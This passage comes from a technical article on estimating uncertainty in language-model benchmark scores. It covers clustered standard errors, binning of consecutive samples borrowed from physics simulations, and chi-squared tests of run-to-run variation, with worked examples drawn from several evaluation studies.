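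The correction worked less well for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. Coverage was 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten. The pilot's estimates of ρ for this score ranged from 0 to 0.61, depending on which 15 questions it included. A pilot of 24 questions raised coverage with ten templates to 82%, so noise in the estimate of ρ explains part of the low coverage. Qiu suspects that the simple formula also omits features of the sampling plan that matter more for pass@16, but could not separate the two causes. Until someone does, Qiu recommends labelling such intervals as uncalibrated.

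The pilot run to estimate ρ for GSM-Symbolic took 2,560 model calls, compared with 1,600 for one evaluation, so a special pilot is worthwhile only if many evaluations reuse its ρ. Estimating ρ from published results takes no new model calls, and on SWE-bench three earlier systems worked nearly as well as ten. But ρ depends on both the model and the benchmark. Across the SWE-bench systems it mostly ranged from 0.007 to 0.073, which for 20 tasks per repository means widening the interval by 6% to 55%. A ρ borrowed from other systems suits a typical system but may be far off for an unusual one.

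### Choosing the labels

All of these methods assume that the grouping is correct, but a wrong grouping can still appear to work. Qiu shows this with the earlier draws from MATH-500, which used only 12 of its 35 groups at a time. MATH-500 has no labels for shared sources, so Qiu treated the groups as sources. The pilot's ρ of 0.40 then predicted that the standard deviation would grow by a factor of 3.14, close to the measured 2.87, and the correction raised coverage from 58% to 95%.

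The scores varied across draws because the mix of subjects and difficulty varied. When Qiu kept that mix the same in every draw, the naive interval covered the target 99% of the time. The variation is not proof that problems in a group share some hidden source, since the design effect fits whenever a grouping accounts for some of the variance, whatever the reason. Qiu therefore advises fixing the mix first and then computing ρ for labels that would still change from one evaluation to the next.

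*GYROval* cites the economist Alberto Abadie and colleagues for the same principle, that whether to cluster depends on how the sample was drawn, and that correlation within groups is not enough to justify it. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares neighbouring models in a ranking on MMLU-Pro and groups the questions by their 14 subjects. The median design effect for the difference between two models was 1.88, but for two pairs it was 6.7 and 31.5, because a few subjects accounted for most of the gap. These estimates are uncertain because there are only 14 groups. By Abadie's principle, they apply only to a claim about subjects in general, not to a comparison that always uses the same 14 subjects in the same proportions.

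The right correction can differ between two comparisons in the same dataset. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), four models answered each of 120 prompts five times. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, so for comparing one set of prompts with another, such as prompts in different languages, the 2,400 answers gave as much information as about 407 independent ones. Shared prompts make comparisons between models more precise, because a prompt that raises every model's result cancels out of the difference. Applying the same design effect there would widen the interval when it should be narrower. Miller's solution is to compute the two models' difference on each question and apply the clustered formula to the differences, which removes the shared difficulty and accounts for any remaining correlation.

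Labels can also sit at the wrong level. Templates of different difficulty in GSM-Symbolic often come from the same original question. Qiu first separated the pilot from the test data by template, and found that most of the pilot's original questions had reached the test data through another template. Separating them by original question left the results for single attempts unchanged but lowered the coverage for pass@16 with ten templates from 80% to 76%. (The new pilot also contained fewer distinct questions, which may explain part of the drop.)

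The assumption of independence between groups is harder to check, because the formula leaves out pairs of outputs from different groups, which are the only pairs that could show the assumption is false. In the batched example from earlier sections, 1,000 outputs in 20 server batches had a true standard error of 2.9 points and a naive one of 1.55. Suppose the questions also belong to passages, with each passage's questions scattered at random over the batches, and the evaluator clusters by passage. Two questions on the same passage rarely share a batch, so the clustered standard error stays near 1.55, even though the evaluator appears to have accounted for the dependence. Clustering by batch would have worked, but the evaluator may not know the batch boundaries, and at best the order of the outputs preserves some trace of them.

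Clustered standard errors cannot account for a run effect, a shift shared by every sample in the run. All the samples belong to one group, so their deviations from the mean add up to zero, and the clustered standard error is practically zero however large the shift.

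## Error estimates from bins of consecutive samples

An evaluator who doesn't know the batch boundaries may still know the order in which the model generated its outputs. If outputs produced close together share something, such as a server batch or a temporary fault, that order can partly replace the missing labels. Physicists face the same problem when they simulate a material step by step, because each simulated state is a small change to the previous one. Their usual remedy is a five-step procedure called *binning*, also known as blocking or the method of batch means.

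1. Keep the scores in the order of generation.
2. Cut them into B bins of b consecutive samples each.
3. Average the scores in each bin.
4. Divide the standard deviation of the B bin means by √B.
5. Repeat with larger bins until the result stops rising.

The level at which it stops rising, the *plateau*, is the estimated standard error. Janke (2002), in *Statistical Analysis of Simulations*, recommends binning for everyday use because it is more convenient than a full analysis of the correlations, though somewhat less accurate.

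The fourth step is to compute the clustered standard error using the bins as groups, so the bins must be long enough to be roughly independent of each other.

### Why the estimate rises

In the earlier example, 1,000 outputs come in 20 batches of 50, with an accuracy of 60% and a correlation of 0.05 within each batch. Bins of one output give the naive standard error, 1.55 points. Bins of ten outputs from the same batch have a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.05, or 1.45, which raises the expected estimate to 1.9 points. Bins of 25 give 2.3 points. Bins of 50 each contain exactly one batch and give 2.9 points, the true standard error. Bins of 100 each contain two whole batches and also give 2.9 points, because the batches are independent.

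Physicists often enlarge the bins by repeated pairing, a procedure Flyvbjerg and Petersen popularised in 1989. The analyst averages the first score with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, then does the same with the resulting averages. Each round halves the number of bins and leaves the overall mean unchanged.

Suppose there are B bins whose means have variance v, and that two neighbouring bins have covariance g. The estimated variance of the score is v/B. The average of two neighbouring bins has variance (v + g)/2, and there are B/2 such averages, so the new estimate is

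[(v + g)/2] / (B/2) = v/B + g/B

Each pairing therefore adds g/B. The estimate rises while neighbouring bins are positively correlated, stays the same when they are uncorrelated, and falls when they are negatively correlated. In the batched example, two neighbouring bins of 25 from the same batch have a covariance of 0.05 × 0.24 = 0.012. Dividing by 40 bins gives 0.0003, the increase in variance when the standard error goes from 2.3 to 2.9 points.

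Jonsson (2018), in *Standard error estimation by an automated blocking method*, proved that enough rounds of averaging adjacent pairs remove the error caused by ignoring correlation between samples, if the series is long enough and meets two conditions, either of which an evaluation run can violate. The series must be stationary, meaning that its mean is constant and the covariance between two samples depends only on how far apart they are. That covariance must also approach zero as the distance grows.

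### Correlation that fades with distance

A server batch has sharp edges, but other influences fade gradually. The correlation between samples a given distance apart in a sequence is the *autocorrelation* at that distance. The simplest model of fading is the first-order autoregressive process,

yᵢ − μ = φ(yᵢ₋₁ − μ) + eᵢ

where φ is between 0 and 1 and the eᵢ are independent noise. For scores of 0 and 1, the same correlations arise if each score copies the previous one with probability φ and is otherwise a fresh draw. Samples k places apart have a correlation of φᵏ. A long run of n samples has about 2n ordered pairs at each short distance, so

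Var(ȳ) ≈ (σ²/n) × [1 + 2(φ + φ² + φ³ + …)] = (σ²/n) × (1 + φ)/(1 − φ)

The naive standard error must therefore be multiplied by √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ)). The multiplier is 1.11 when φ is 0.1, 1.73 when it is 0.5, and 4.36 when it is 0.9.

*Estimating errors reliably in Monte Carlo simulations of the Ehrenfest model* (Ambegaokar and Troyer, 2009) illustrates the problem with 50 fleas on two dogs. At each step, a randomly chosen flea jumps to the other dog, and the simulation estimates how often one dog carries a given number of fleas. When the program placed all 50 fleas again for each of 10,000 samples, the exact answers lay within one standard error about two-thirds of the time, as they should. When it recorded the count after every jump, the error bars were far too small, and two simulations with different random seeds disagreed. Their curves still looked smooth, which made the results seem more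 precise than they were.

The number of fleas on one dog has exactly the fading correlation described above. If the dog has 10 more fleas than its average of 25, the expected surplus after one jump is 9.6, so φ is 0.96. The naive standard error of the average count is therefore too small by a factor of √(1.96/0.04), or 7. Counts from ten thousand jumps estimate the average about as precisely as 200 independent counts would.

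The correlation time depends on the quantity being measured. Ambegaokar and Troyer found a shorter correlation time for the share of time a dog has exactly 25 fleas than for the number of fleas on it. An evaluator who reports both accuracy and refusal rate from one run therefore needs a separate binning curve for each.

Deserno (2019), in *Analytical expressions for the blocking error of exponentially correlated Gaussian data*, derived the whole curve for this kind of correlation. With bins of b samples, the expected estimate is approximately the naive standard error multiplied by

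√[ (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) − 2φ(1 − φᵇ)/(b(1 − φ)²) ]

The second term is the variance that the bins still miss. For large bins, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/b, because the samples on either side of each boundary remain correlated and doubling the bin size removes only half of the boundaries. For this reason, *Monte Carlo errors with less errors*, a paper on analysing simulation data, recommends adding up the estimated autocorrelations directly instead of binning.

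The shape of the curve depends on how the samples are correlated. With φ = 0.55, a run of 1,000 has a true standard error of 2.9 points, the same as in the batched example. But bins of ten give an estimate of 2.6 points, compared with 1.9 in the batched example, and bins of 25 give 2.8. The estimate rises faster because the correlation is strong between neighbours and almost gone ten samples later, whereas in a batch it is weak but lasts for 50 samples.

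A weak correlation that persists across many samples is hard to detect from the autocorrelation at any single distance. In the batched example, neighbouring scores have a correlation of about 0.05, and an autocorrelation estimated from 1,000 samples has a standard error of about 0.03. Binning makes the correlation easier to detect because it combines the small correlations at many distances. If the samples were independent, a standard error estimated from 20 bins would exceed the naive estimate by more than 26% in only 5% of runs, compared with about 98% of runs in the batched example, provided the bins match the batches.

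### How large to make the bins

Large bins have a cost, because an estimate from few bins is noisy. If the bin means are roughly normal and independent, the relative error of the estimated standard error is about

1/√(2(B − 1))

The uncertainty in the error estimate is 7% with 100 bins, 16% with 20, 24% with ten and 41% with four. *The Static Potential in the SU(2) Higgs Model*, a particle physics study, used 800 bins and reports an uncertainty of 2.5%, as the formula predicts. Few evaluation runs have enough outputs for 800 bins. *Lattice QCD for Novices*, an introduction to simulating quarks, recommends doubling the bin size until the errors stop growing, which typically leaves 50 to 100 bins. If each bin is a batch of 50 outputs, an evaluator would need 2,500 to 5,000 outputs.

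To allow for this noise, the interval should use a multiplier from the t distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom instead of 1.96. With 20 bins the multiplier is 2.09, and a standard error of 2.9 points gives a 95% interval of 60% plus or minus 6.0 points. For the same standard error, the half-width is 6.5 points with ten bins and 9.2 with four. The t distribution corrects only for having few bins, so the interval is still too narrow if the bins are too short and remain correlated.

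Noise also makes the plateau hard to recognise. In the batched example, the estimate from 20 bins is typically off by about 0.5 points, and the estimate from 10 bins by about 0.7. A single run could easily give 3.2 points with bins of 50 and 2.4 with bins of 100, although the expected value is the same. The problem persists in much larger datasets. *Bias-Corrected Machine-Learning Estimation of Chiral Condensate Cumulants* (2026), another particle physics study, tried block sizes from 1 to 1,000 and found irregular oscillations that made the best size hard to identify. It preferred sizes close to those that divide the data exactly, to avoid discarding a remainder.

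Choosing a bin size from such a curve by eye can bias the error estimate. Picking the highest point tends to overstate the error, and stopping at the first dip tends to understate it. An evaluator who has some idea how long the disturbances last, perhaps from the provider's batch size, can avoid both biases by fixing the bin size in advance.

A common guide bases the bin length on the integrated autocorrelation time, τ, which for the autoregressive process is half of (1 + φ)/(1 − φ). According to *Phase Transitions in Disordered Systems* (2010), the estimate stops growing when bins are about 20τ long. By Deserno's formula, bins of that length still underestimate the variance by about 5% and the standard error by about 2.5%, which hardly matters. But when φ is 0.9, τ is 9.5 and the bins need to be 190 samples long, so a run of 1,000 samples has room for only five bins.

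If the curve has no plateau, its last point is not a safe substitute. Ambegaokar and Troyer's estimate was still rising at the largest bin sizes after 10,000 flea jumps, and it began to level off only in a simulation of 100,000 jumps. They conclude that a curve without a plateau requires a much longer simulation. Janke's example needed even more data, a million energy measurements from a small simulated magnet. Their 2τ was about 54, so they were equivalent to about 18,500 independent measurements.

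Jonsson replaced the visual search for a plateau with a statistical test. After each round of pairing, the program estimates the covariance between neighbouring bins and tests whether the covariances from that round onward are jointly larger than chance would explain. It takes its error estimate from the first round where they are not. The procedure needs no supervision, but like any such test, it can miss a real correlation when there is too little data.

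Ichibha, Hongo and colleagues (2019), in *Making the most of data*, checked how often error bars from automatic methods contain the true mean. They simulated the energy of a neon atom with three techniques and several simulation lengths, running each combination 1,000 times. Error bars of one standard error should contain the true mean 68% of the time. For short series from two of the techniques, every method fell short of 68%, and a version of blocking did worst because its stopping test worked poorly on so few values and chose bins that were too short. For the third technique, the same version of blocking was the best method at every length. Ichibha and colleagues suggest that it did better there because the data were further from a normal distribution, which the other methods handled badly.

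These results are a reason for caution about short runs, but they don't show that binning would fail on benchmark scores. Neighbouring samples in the physicists' series were strongly correlated, while those in an evaluation may be only weakly correlated. The best method also varied, even among three simulations of the same atom.

### When the order misleads

Binning relies on related samples being close together in the list. The table shows how the expected estimate changes when they are not, or when something else varies along the list. Every row has 1,000 outputs and an overall accuracy of 60%. The first four rows have groups of about 50 outputs with a within-group correlation of 0.05, and the last two have no such groups.

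| Arrangement | Bins of 10 (points) | Bins of 50 (points) | Bins of 100 (points) | True standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bins match the batches | 1.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Each bin of 50 straddles two batches | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Outputs shuffled after the run | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Twenty servers used in rotation | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Run effect with a standard deviation of 2 points | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
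| Easy half of the questions first | 3.3 | 7.0 | 10.1 | 1.2 |

If the first batch holds only 25 outputs, for example, the bins don't line up with the batches. Each bin of 50 then contains half of one batch and half of the next, so neighbouring bins share a batch and remain correlated. Larger bins reduce the resulting error in the estimate but leave fewer bins. Repeated pairing from single outputs has the same problem, because its bin sizes are powers of two and none is a multiple of 50. On average, it estimates a standard error of about 2.6 points with bins of 64 and 2.7 with bins of 128. Only seven full bins remain at the larger size.

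Shuffling the outputs after the run spreads each batch across all the bins, so the curve stays flat near the naive value, as it would for independent samples. Janke gives a related warning that three simulated series, one independent and two strongly correlated, produced the same histogram, because a histogram discards the order. An evaluator can accidentally lose the order by saving results by question number, or by sending many requests in parallel and logging them as they finish. A record of when the server processed each request would preserve the order.

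Sending requests to 20 servers in rotation produces the same flat curve, even though the log is in order. Every block of 20 consecutive outputs contains one from each server, so all long bins have nearly the same mix of servers. The effects shared by outputs from the same server therefore barely change the mean from bin to bin, and comparing bin means doesn't detect them. If the log records which server produced each output, clustering by server solves the problem.

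A run effect is the extreme case. It shifts every bin mean equally, so the plateau is perfectly flat and still too low.

Slow drift lies between a temporary disturbance and a run effect. *FcsIT* (2026), which describes software for a fluorescence technique, notes that error estimates computed from chunks of a measurement become inaccurate when drift or oscillation in the laser's power correlates the chunks. An evaluation would have a similar problem if the provider's service slowly deteriorated over an afternoon. The binned estimate would keep rising as the bins were made longer, until there were too few bins to trust it.

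Sorted questions cause the opposite error. The last row is the earlier test with 500 questions at 90% accuracy and 500 at 30%, asked in that order. The bin means differ mainly because the questions differ in difficulty. The estimate roughly triples as the bin size increases from 10 to 100, in proportion to the square root of the bin size. *Lattice QCD for Novices* treats this growth as a sign of strong correlation between bins. But the true standard error for repeated runs on this list is 1.2 points, so bins of 100 overstate it by a factor of eight.

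An evaluator can avoid this problem by putting the questions in random order before the run and then keeping the scores in the order they were generated. Difficulty then varies randomly along the sequence, so any rise in the curve beyond chance points to something in the run itself. For a fixed list of questions, the plateau still includes variation from differences in difficulty, as the naive standard error does. An evaluator with many earlier runs could remove most of this excess by subtracting each question's average score before binning, which would leave any disturbance specific to the new run.

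### Uses with language models

Researchers have applied methods related to binning to language models, mostly the *block bootstrap*, which is the cluster bootstrap with blocks of consecutive samples in place of labelled groups. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) used it to compare the prediction errors of five model designs on text from Wikipedia. The test batches came from the text in order, so neighbouring batches might have been similar. Resampling blocks of five or ten batches widened the intervals by at most 9% and did not change the conclusion of any of the ten comparisons. Two block sizes were too few to show whether the widths had reached a plateau.

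*Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?* (2026) also resampled stretches of a test stream of 1,280 batches, each with 8,192 tokens. One analysis used 80 blocks of 16 batches (131,072 tokens) each. The resulting intervals exclude variation from retraining the models, as stated in the paper. In both studies the models predicted existing text, so any correlation between neighbouring batches could come from the text itself and would be little evidence about servers or samplers.

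*The Dice Roll Method* (2026) is closer to an ordinary evaluation, because it repeatedly sends the same query to a model and counts the brands that the model recommends. It uses blocks of two consecutive answers, a length that was not tuned. Blocks this short capture only the correlation between adjacent answers. In the batched example, bins of two would raise the standard error from 1.55 to 1.59 points, but the true value is 2.9.

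In the same study, a bootstrap produced a convincing curve that contained no evidence about long-range dependence. The study's first version fitted several formulas to the fall in standard error as the number of answers grew. The revised version explains that the bootstrap draws its blocks independently, so the expected standard error must fall as one over the square root of the number of answers, whatever the data. The revision dropped the comparison between formulas because it had measured only resampling noise.

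Serial correlation can be stronger within conversations, where each reply depends on the earlier ones. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) examined 66 measures in 202 conversations between people and language models, with 11,639 pairs of turns. The average correlation between neighbouring turns ranged from 0.057, for a measure of how far the content moved in one turn, to 0.928 for running totals. By the autoregressive formula, the 11,639 values of a running total carry about as much information as 435 independent values. Schessl then resampled whole conversations instead of bins. After the two corrections, 34 of the 81 associations that had seemed significant were no longer significant.

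Each running total includes the values before it, so the correlation between running totals can't be used to predict the correlation between scores from separate calls on a benchmark. Repeated binning until the standard error levels off is a method from physics simulation, and no published test has measured its coverage on benchmark scores. Physicists developed it on series of many thousands or millions of values, while an evaluation may have 1,000 scores and a correlation of a few hundredths. A provider that knows its batch boundaries could test the method by comparing the binned standard error with the clustered standard error on the same outputs.

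## Checking one run against others

A shift that affects every sample in a run equally doesn't change the differences between those samples, so an evaluator can detect it only by comparing the run with others. Physicists make the same comparison with simulations. The software that accompanies *Monte Carlo errors with less errors* can combine several independent simulations and test whether they agree. An evaluator can check whether scores from different runs differ by more than expected from their standard errors.

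### The chi-squared test

Suppose an evaluator has R runs of the same size. Call the score of run r xᵣ, the mean of the R scores M, and the stated standard error of one score SE. The test statistic is

Q = Σ (xᵣ − M)² / SE²

If the runs are independent, the scores are roughly normal and SE is correct, Q follows a chi-squared distribution with R − 1 degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of the sum of R − 1 squared independent standard normal variables. Its mean is R − 1 rather than R because M is calculated from the same scores and so lies closer to them than the true mean does. A Q far above R − 1 means that the runs vary too much for the stated error.

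If five runs of 1,000 samples each, with new questions in every run, score 57%, 61.5%, 59%, 63.5% and 59%, their mean is 60% and the squared deviations add up to 25.5. The naive standard error is 1.55 points, and dividing 25.5 by its square, 2.4, gives a Q of 10.6. With four degrees of freedom, chance alone produces a Q above 9.5 in 5% of cases and above 10.6 in 3%, so these runs probably differ by more than sampling error.

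Medical researchers use the same statistic, under the name Cochran's Q, to check whether separate trials of a treatment agree. *Underestimating the uncertainty of aggregated results* (2023) applies it to measurements of the mass of the W boson, a subatomic particle. It also uses the ratio Q/(R − 1) to compare sets with different numbers of measurements. For the five runs the ratio is 2.7, so the scores have 2.7 times the variance expected from the standard error.

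### Estimating the run effect

The sample variance of the scores, S² = Σ(xᵣ − M)²/(R − 1), estimates the whole variance of a run's score, which is SE² + τ² when there is a run effect with variance τ². Subtraction therefore gives an estimate of the run effect:

τ² ≈ S² − SE², or zero if the difference is negative

In the example, S² is 6.4 and SE² is 2.4, so τ² is about 4 and the run effect has an estimated standard deviation of 2 points.

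Runs of different sizes have different standard errors, so each run gets a weight wᵣ = 1/SEᵣ², and M becomes the weighted mean. The usual estimate is then the DerSimonian–Laird formula, which *The impact of violating the independence assumption in meta-analysis on biomarker discovery* gives as

τ² ≈ [Q − (R − 1)] / [Σwᵣ − Σwᵣ²/Σwᵣ]

again with zero in place of a negative value. For equal weights it reduces to the subtraction above.

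Measurement specialists call excess variance of unknown origin *dark uncertainty*. *Atomic clock frequency ratios with fractional uncertainty ≤ 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁸* (2025) allows for it in two ways. One multiplies every stated uncertainty by the Birge ratio, √(Q/(R − 1)). The other adds the same extra variance to every measurement. For the five equal runs, both raise the standard error from 1.55 to 2.5 points. They differ when one run is much longer than the rest. Adding variance matches a run effect better, because a run effect shifts a long run as much as a short one, while the Birge ratio would raise the naive standard error of a 100,000-sample run only from 0.155 to 0.25 points.

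An evaluator can also get an interval from the run scores alone, without using any standard error from within a run:

M ± t × S/√R

where t comes from the t distribution with R − 1 degrees of freedom. For the five runs, t is 2.78 and the interval is 60% plus or minus 3.1 points. Pooling all 5,000 samples as if they were independent would give plus or minus 1.4. The wider interval allows for any pattern of correlation within runs, as long as the runs themselves are independent and their scores are roughly normal.

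*Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis* states that the standard DerSimonian–Laird interval tends to be too narrow with fewer than about ten studies. It recommends the Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method, which uses the t distribution to allow for uncertainty about τ². When all runs are the same size, that method gives the interval above.

### Output noise and question noise

The five runs in the example each used new questions, so s/√n was the right standard error to compare them with. Most evaluators who repeat a run keep the same questions, and s/√n is then too large for this comparison because it includes the variation from drawing questions.

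The right standard of comparison is Wang's prediction noise, which has variance W/N, where W is again the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the N questions. Wang gives two ways to estimate this variance. An evaluator can run the whole test several times and take the variance of the scores, or measure how much the answers to each question vary and average over questions. Wang prefers the second because it is more precise when the model's answers to different questions are independent.

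That independence is exactly what is in doubt here. Without it, the variance of a run's score on fixed questions is

W/N + (1/N²) × Σ Cov(yᵢ, yⱼ)

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same run. The variance of the run scores includes these covariances, while the average variance within questions leaves them out. A gap between Wang's two estimates that is too large for chance is therefore evidence of shared structure.

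The test needs an unbiased estimate of W. This estimate is the average of p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) across questions, multiplied by R/(R − 1), where p̂ᵢ is the share of the R runs in which the model got question i right. With five runs, leaving out the factor R/(R − 1) makes W 20% too small and Q 25% too large. With the factor included, Q is algebraically the same as Cochran's Q, the test that Zhou and colleagues used to compare their five request labels.

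The result can depend on which standard error is used to compute Q. GPT-4.1 solved 59.6% of Zhou and colleagues' 99 programming problems under their detailed prompt. The naive standard error for one run is 4.9 points, but the output noise is only 2.3 points. Suppose there were also a run effect with a standard deviation of 4 points. Scores from repeated runs would then vary about twice as much as output noise alone could explain. But if Q were computed with the naive standard error, it would average about 3.5 for five runs, slightly below the 4 expected with no run effect.

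Bjarnason and colleagues' data show the same mismatch on a larger scale. They ran twelve agent setups ten times each on the same 500 software tasks. The standard deviations between runs were 0.7 to 1.8 points, and each was below the setup's naive standard error, which ranged from 1.7 to 2.2. Summing Q over the twelve setups gives about 53 on 108 degrees of freedom, which is far too low to be chance. The runs agree this closely because they share the same tasks, so their agreement is not evidence that there is no run effect.

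Two of the setups allow a fairer comparison, because Bjarnason and colleagues report both the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts and the share solved all five times. The difference between these is the share of tasks with mixed results. For a task with success chance p, the probability of a mixed result is 5q − 5q², where q = p(1 − p). Since q cannot exceed 0.25, the average of q across tasks, W, is between 3/15 and 4/15 of the mixed share. For the model DeepSWE-preview, the mixed share was 37.4%, so the output noise is between 1.2 and 1.4 points, and the observed standard deviation was 1.5. For Devstral 2, the range is 1.0 to 1.2 points, and the observed standard deviation was 1.1. Neither setup shows a clear run effect, although ten runs could easily miss an effect of about one point.

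A shuffling test avoids the chi-squared approximation. Ali shuffled each question's right and wrong answers among the runs, then counted how often the shuffled run totals varied at least as much as the real ones. Shuffling preserves the number of correct answers per question but breaks any link between questions. In Ali's twelve experiments with separate seeds, the real totals never varied significantly more than the shuffled ones (the smallest p-value was 0.27).

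Runs on the same questions also give an interval only for those questions. Wang makes this point about training curves, which plot a model's score on one fixed test as training proceeds. Two curves may stay clearly apart throughout training and still not show which model would do better on new questions. To extend the interval to new questions, the evaluator adds a term for the choice of questions:

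SE² = S²/R + B/N

where B is the variance of the pᵢ. For GPT-4.1 on the programming problems, five runs with no run effect would have a standard error of about 1.0 point for the same problems and 4.5 points for new ones.

The ratio of prediction noise to data noise can change with temperature, so no fixed factor converts one to the other. Wang measured both kinds of noise in the differences between pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, while the total barely changed.

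### What a few runs can detect

With five runs, the test misses most moderate errors. The table gives the chance of a significant result at the 5% level, assuming normally distributed scores. The second column shows how often the usual 95% interval would contain the true score.

| True spread divided by stated error | Coverage of the usual interval | 2 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
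| 1.2 | 90% | 10% | 16% | 23% | 34% |
| 1.5 | 81% | 19% | 38% | 58% | 82% |
| 2.0 | 67% | 33% | 67% | 90% | 99% |

If the true spread between runs is 1.5 times the stated standard error, the usual confidence interval misses the true value nearly four times as often as it should, yet comparing five runs detects the problem only 38% of the time. Even when the true spread is twice the stated error, five runs fail to detect the problem a third of the time.

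*Heterogeneity in Meta-Analyses of Genome-Wide Association Investigations* calls the test "grossly underpowered" when there are very few studies, and notes that researchers usually apply it at the 10% level. With five runs, using that level raises the two detection rates from 38% to 48% and from 67% to 75%, but doubles the number of false alarms.

A non-significant result from five runs is therefore weak evidence that the stated standard error is right. Even if the runs vary exactly as much as predicted (Q = 4), a 95% interval for the ratio of true to stated spread extends from 0.6 to 2.9. The estimate of τ² can also be zero when a run effect exists. With 1,000 new questions per run and a run effect of 2 points, the estimate from five runs is zero in 17% of cases.

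Medical researchers have the same problem. *A Re-Analysis of the Cochrane Library Data* found that more than half of the meta-analyses in a large medical database combined only two or three studies, and it says that an estimate of zero variation between so few studies is a cause for concern. One remedy it suggests is to assume a moderate or large amount of variation and check whether the conclusion still holds. An evaluator could do the same by recalculating an interval with, say, τ = 2 points.

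Summing Q over several models gives a much stronger test if the models' run effects are independent. The 14 models in Zhou and colleagues' main analysis contribute four degrees of freedom each, for a total of 56, which raises the chance of detecting a spread 1.2 times the stated error from 16% to about 64%. The Q totals were 42.7 under one prompt and 53.8 under the other, both below 56. But the request labels did not correspond to separate sessions, so even the summed test could not detect a change from one session to the next.

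### The LiveMCPBench reruns

A large gap between the best and worst runs doesn't necessarily mean that something went wrong. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) ran one model 23 times on the same 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench, a test of agents that use software tools. The scores averaged 69.4%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points, and ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, a difference of 18 tasks.

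With 95 tasks and a score of 69.4%, the naive standard error is 4.7 points. Q is then 22 × (5.4/4.7)², or about 29, on 22 degrees of freedom. Chance alone gives a value that high about 15% of the time. The observed range of 18.9 points is also unremarkable. The largest and smallest of 23 independent draws from a normal distribution are on average 3.9 standard deviations apart, which is 18 points here.

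Vaghasiya and colleagues correctly conclude that a single run is not enough for fine comparisons between models. The naive standard error already gives an interval of plus or minus 9 points, which is too wide for such comparisons. The 23 runs do not prove that this interval is too narrow.

They do not show that the interval is wide enough either, because every run used the same tasks. Any difference in difficulty between the tasks lowers the right yardstick below 4.7 points and raises Q. If difficulty accounts for more than about 15% of the variance of a single outcome, Q becomes significant at the 5% level. If it accounts for half, Q is 57 and the estimated run effect is about 4 points. In Zhou and colleagues' programming problems, difficulty accounted for at least 59% of the variance for each of the 14 models, so a run effect in LiveMCPBench is quite plausible. Vaghasiya and colleagues'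 published totals are not enough to show whether there is one, because calculating the right yardstick requires the results for each task.

The scoring method may make tasks look more alike in difficulty than they are. For every task in every run, one call to a language model writes new grading criteria and another applies them. A borderline attempt can pass under one set of criteria and fail under another. Because these calls are separate for each task, their randomness adds to the output noise but doesn't create a run effect. A run effect would require something that affects many tasks at once, such as an outage of a shared tool.

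### Overdispersion across tasks

Two studies from 2026 found that repeated results vary more than a binomial model predicts, which statisticians call *overdispersion*. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek studied AIME 2025, a mathematics test, and Toolathlon, a test of agents that use tools. They started from the Rasch model, in which the log-odds that an agent solves a task equal the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty. In the binomial version, an agent's attempts at a task are independent and have the success chance given by this formula. Their version draws the chance from a beta distribution around that value, and a parameter κ controls how closely it clusters there. In the usual form of this model, two attempts by the same agent at the same task have a correlation of 1/(κ + 1).

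The beta-binomial model fitted both tests much better. Buran and Čadek conclude that standard methods substantially understate uncertainty, although the ranking of the agents hardly changed. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can find known software vulnerabilities, made the same comparison. The beta-binomial model predicted left-out data better by 155 log units (standard error 21). *HoF-Bench* interprets this as confirming that repeated attempts are more correlated than binomial sampling allows.

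But such a correlation can arise without any run effect. Suppose the Rasch formula gives an agent a 50% chance on a task that the agent in fact always solves. Five attempts will produce five successes. These results are independent given the agent's true chance of 100%, but they look strongly correlated if the chance is assumed to be 50%. Agents have particular strengths and weaknesses that a single ability number leaves out, and these alone would make the beta-binomial model fit better.

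The model cannot separate the two explanations because it uses only the number of successes per task. Shuffling each task's results among the runs removes any run effect but leaves those numbers, and therefore the model's fit, unchanged. Overdispersion in these numbers is a good reason for wider intervals when the conclusion concerns new tasks, but it does not show that the runs differ. It is also compatible with Bjarnason and colleagues' finding that run totals varied less than a binomial model based on overall accuracy predicts, because the overdispersion here concerns successes on individual tasks.

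In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) repeated each of 120 setups 30 times and divided the variance of individual results among its sources. Differences between repeated runs accounted for 1.2% of the variance when the reasoning strategy varied and 0.6% when the model varied, and they conclude that such differences are not the main source of variance. However, these percentages are a poor guide to the error of a score. If a shift shared by all results in a run made up 1.2% of the variance of a single result, the variance of an average over 1,000 results would be 13 times as large as if the results were independent. But some of the 1.2% must be chance, because run averages differ a little even when every result is independent. Only a comparison with the output noise would show how much of it comes from a shared shift.

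### Biases common to every run

Comparing runs cannot reveal a bias that they all share, just as comparing results within one run cannot reveal a bias shared by those results. A shared bias adds the same amount to each score xᵣ and to their mean M, so it cancels out of xᵣ − M. Q and τ² are therefore the same whether the bias is zero or 10 points, however many runs are compared.

Seryakov, a former particle physicist at CERN, illustrates this with two rulers whose centimetres had different lengths. Measuring a cube repeatedly with one ruler shows how steady the readings are but not whether the ruler is right. He met the same problem when he asked a small Llama model to make a poker decision 400 times for each of several opponents' names. The model played differently against some names, but the set of names changed when he raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1, which he could not have discovered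 by repeating the test at 0.7.

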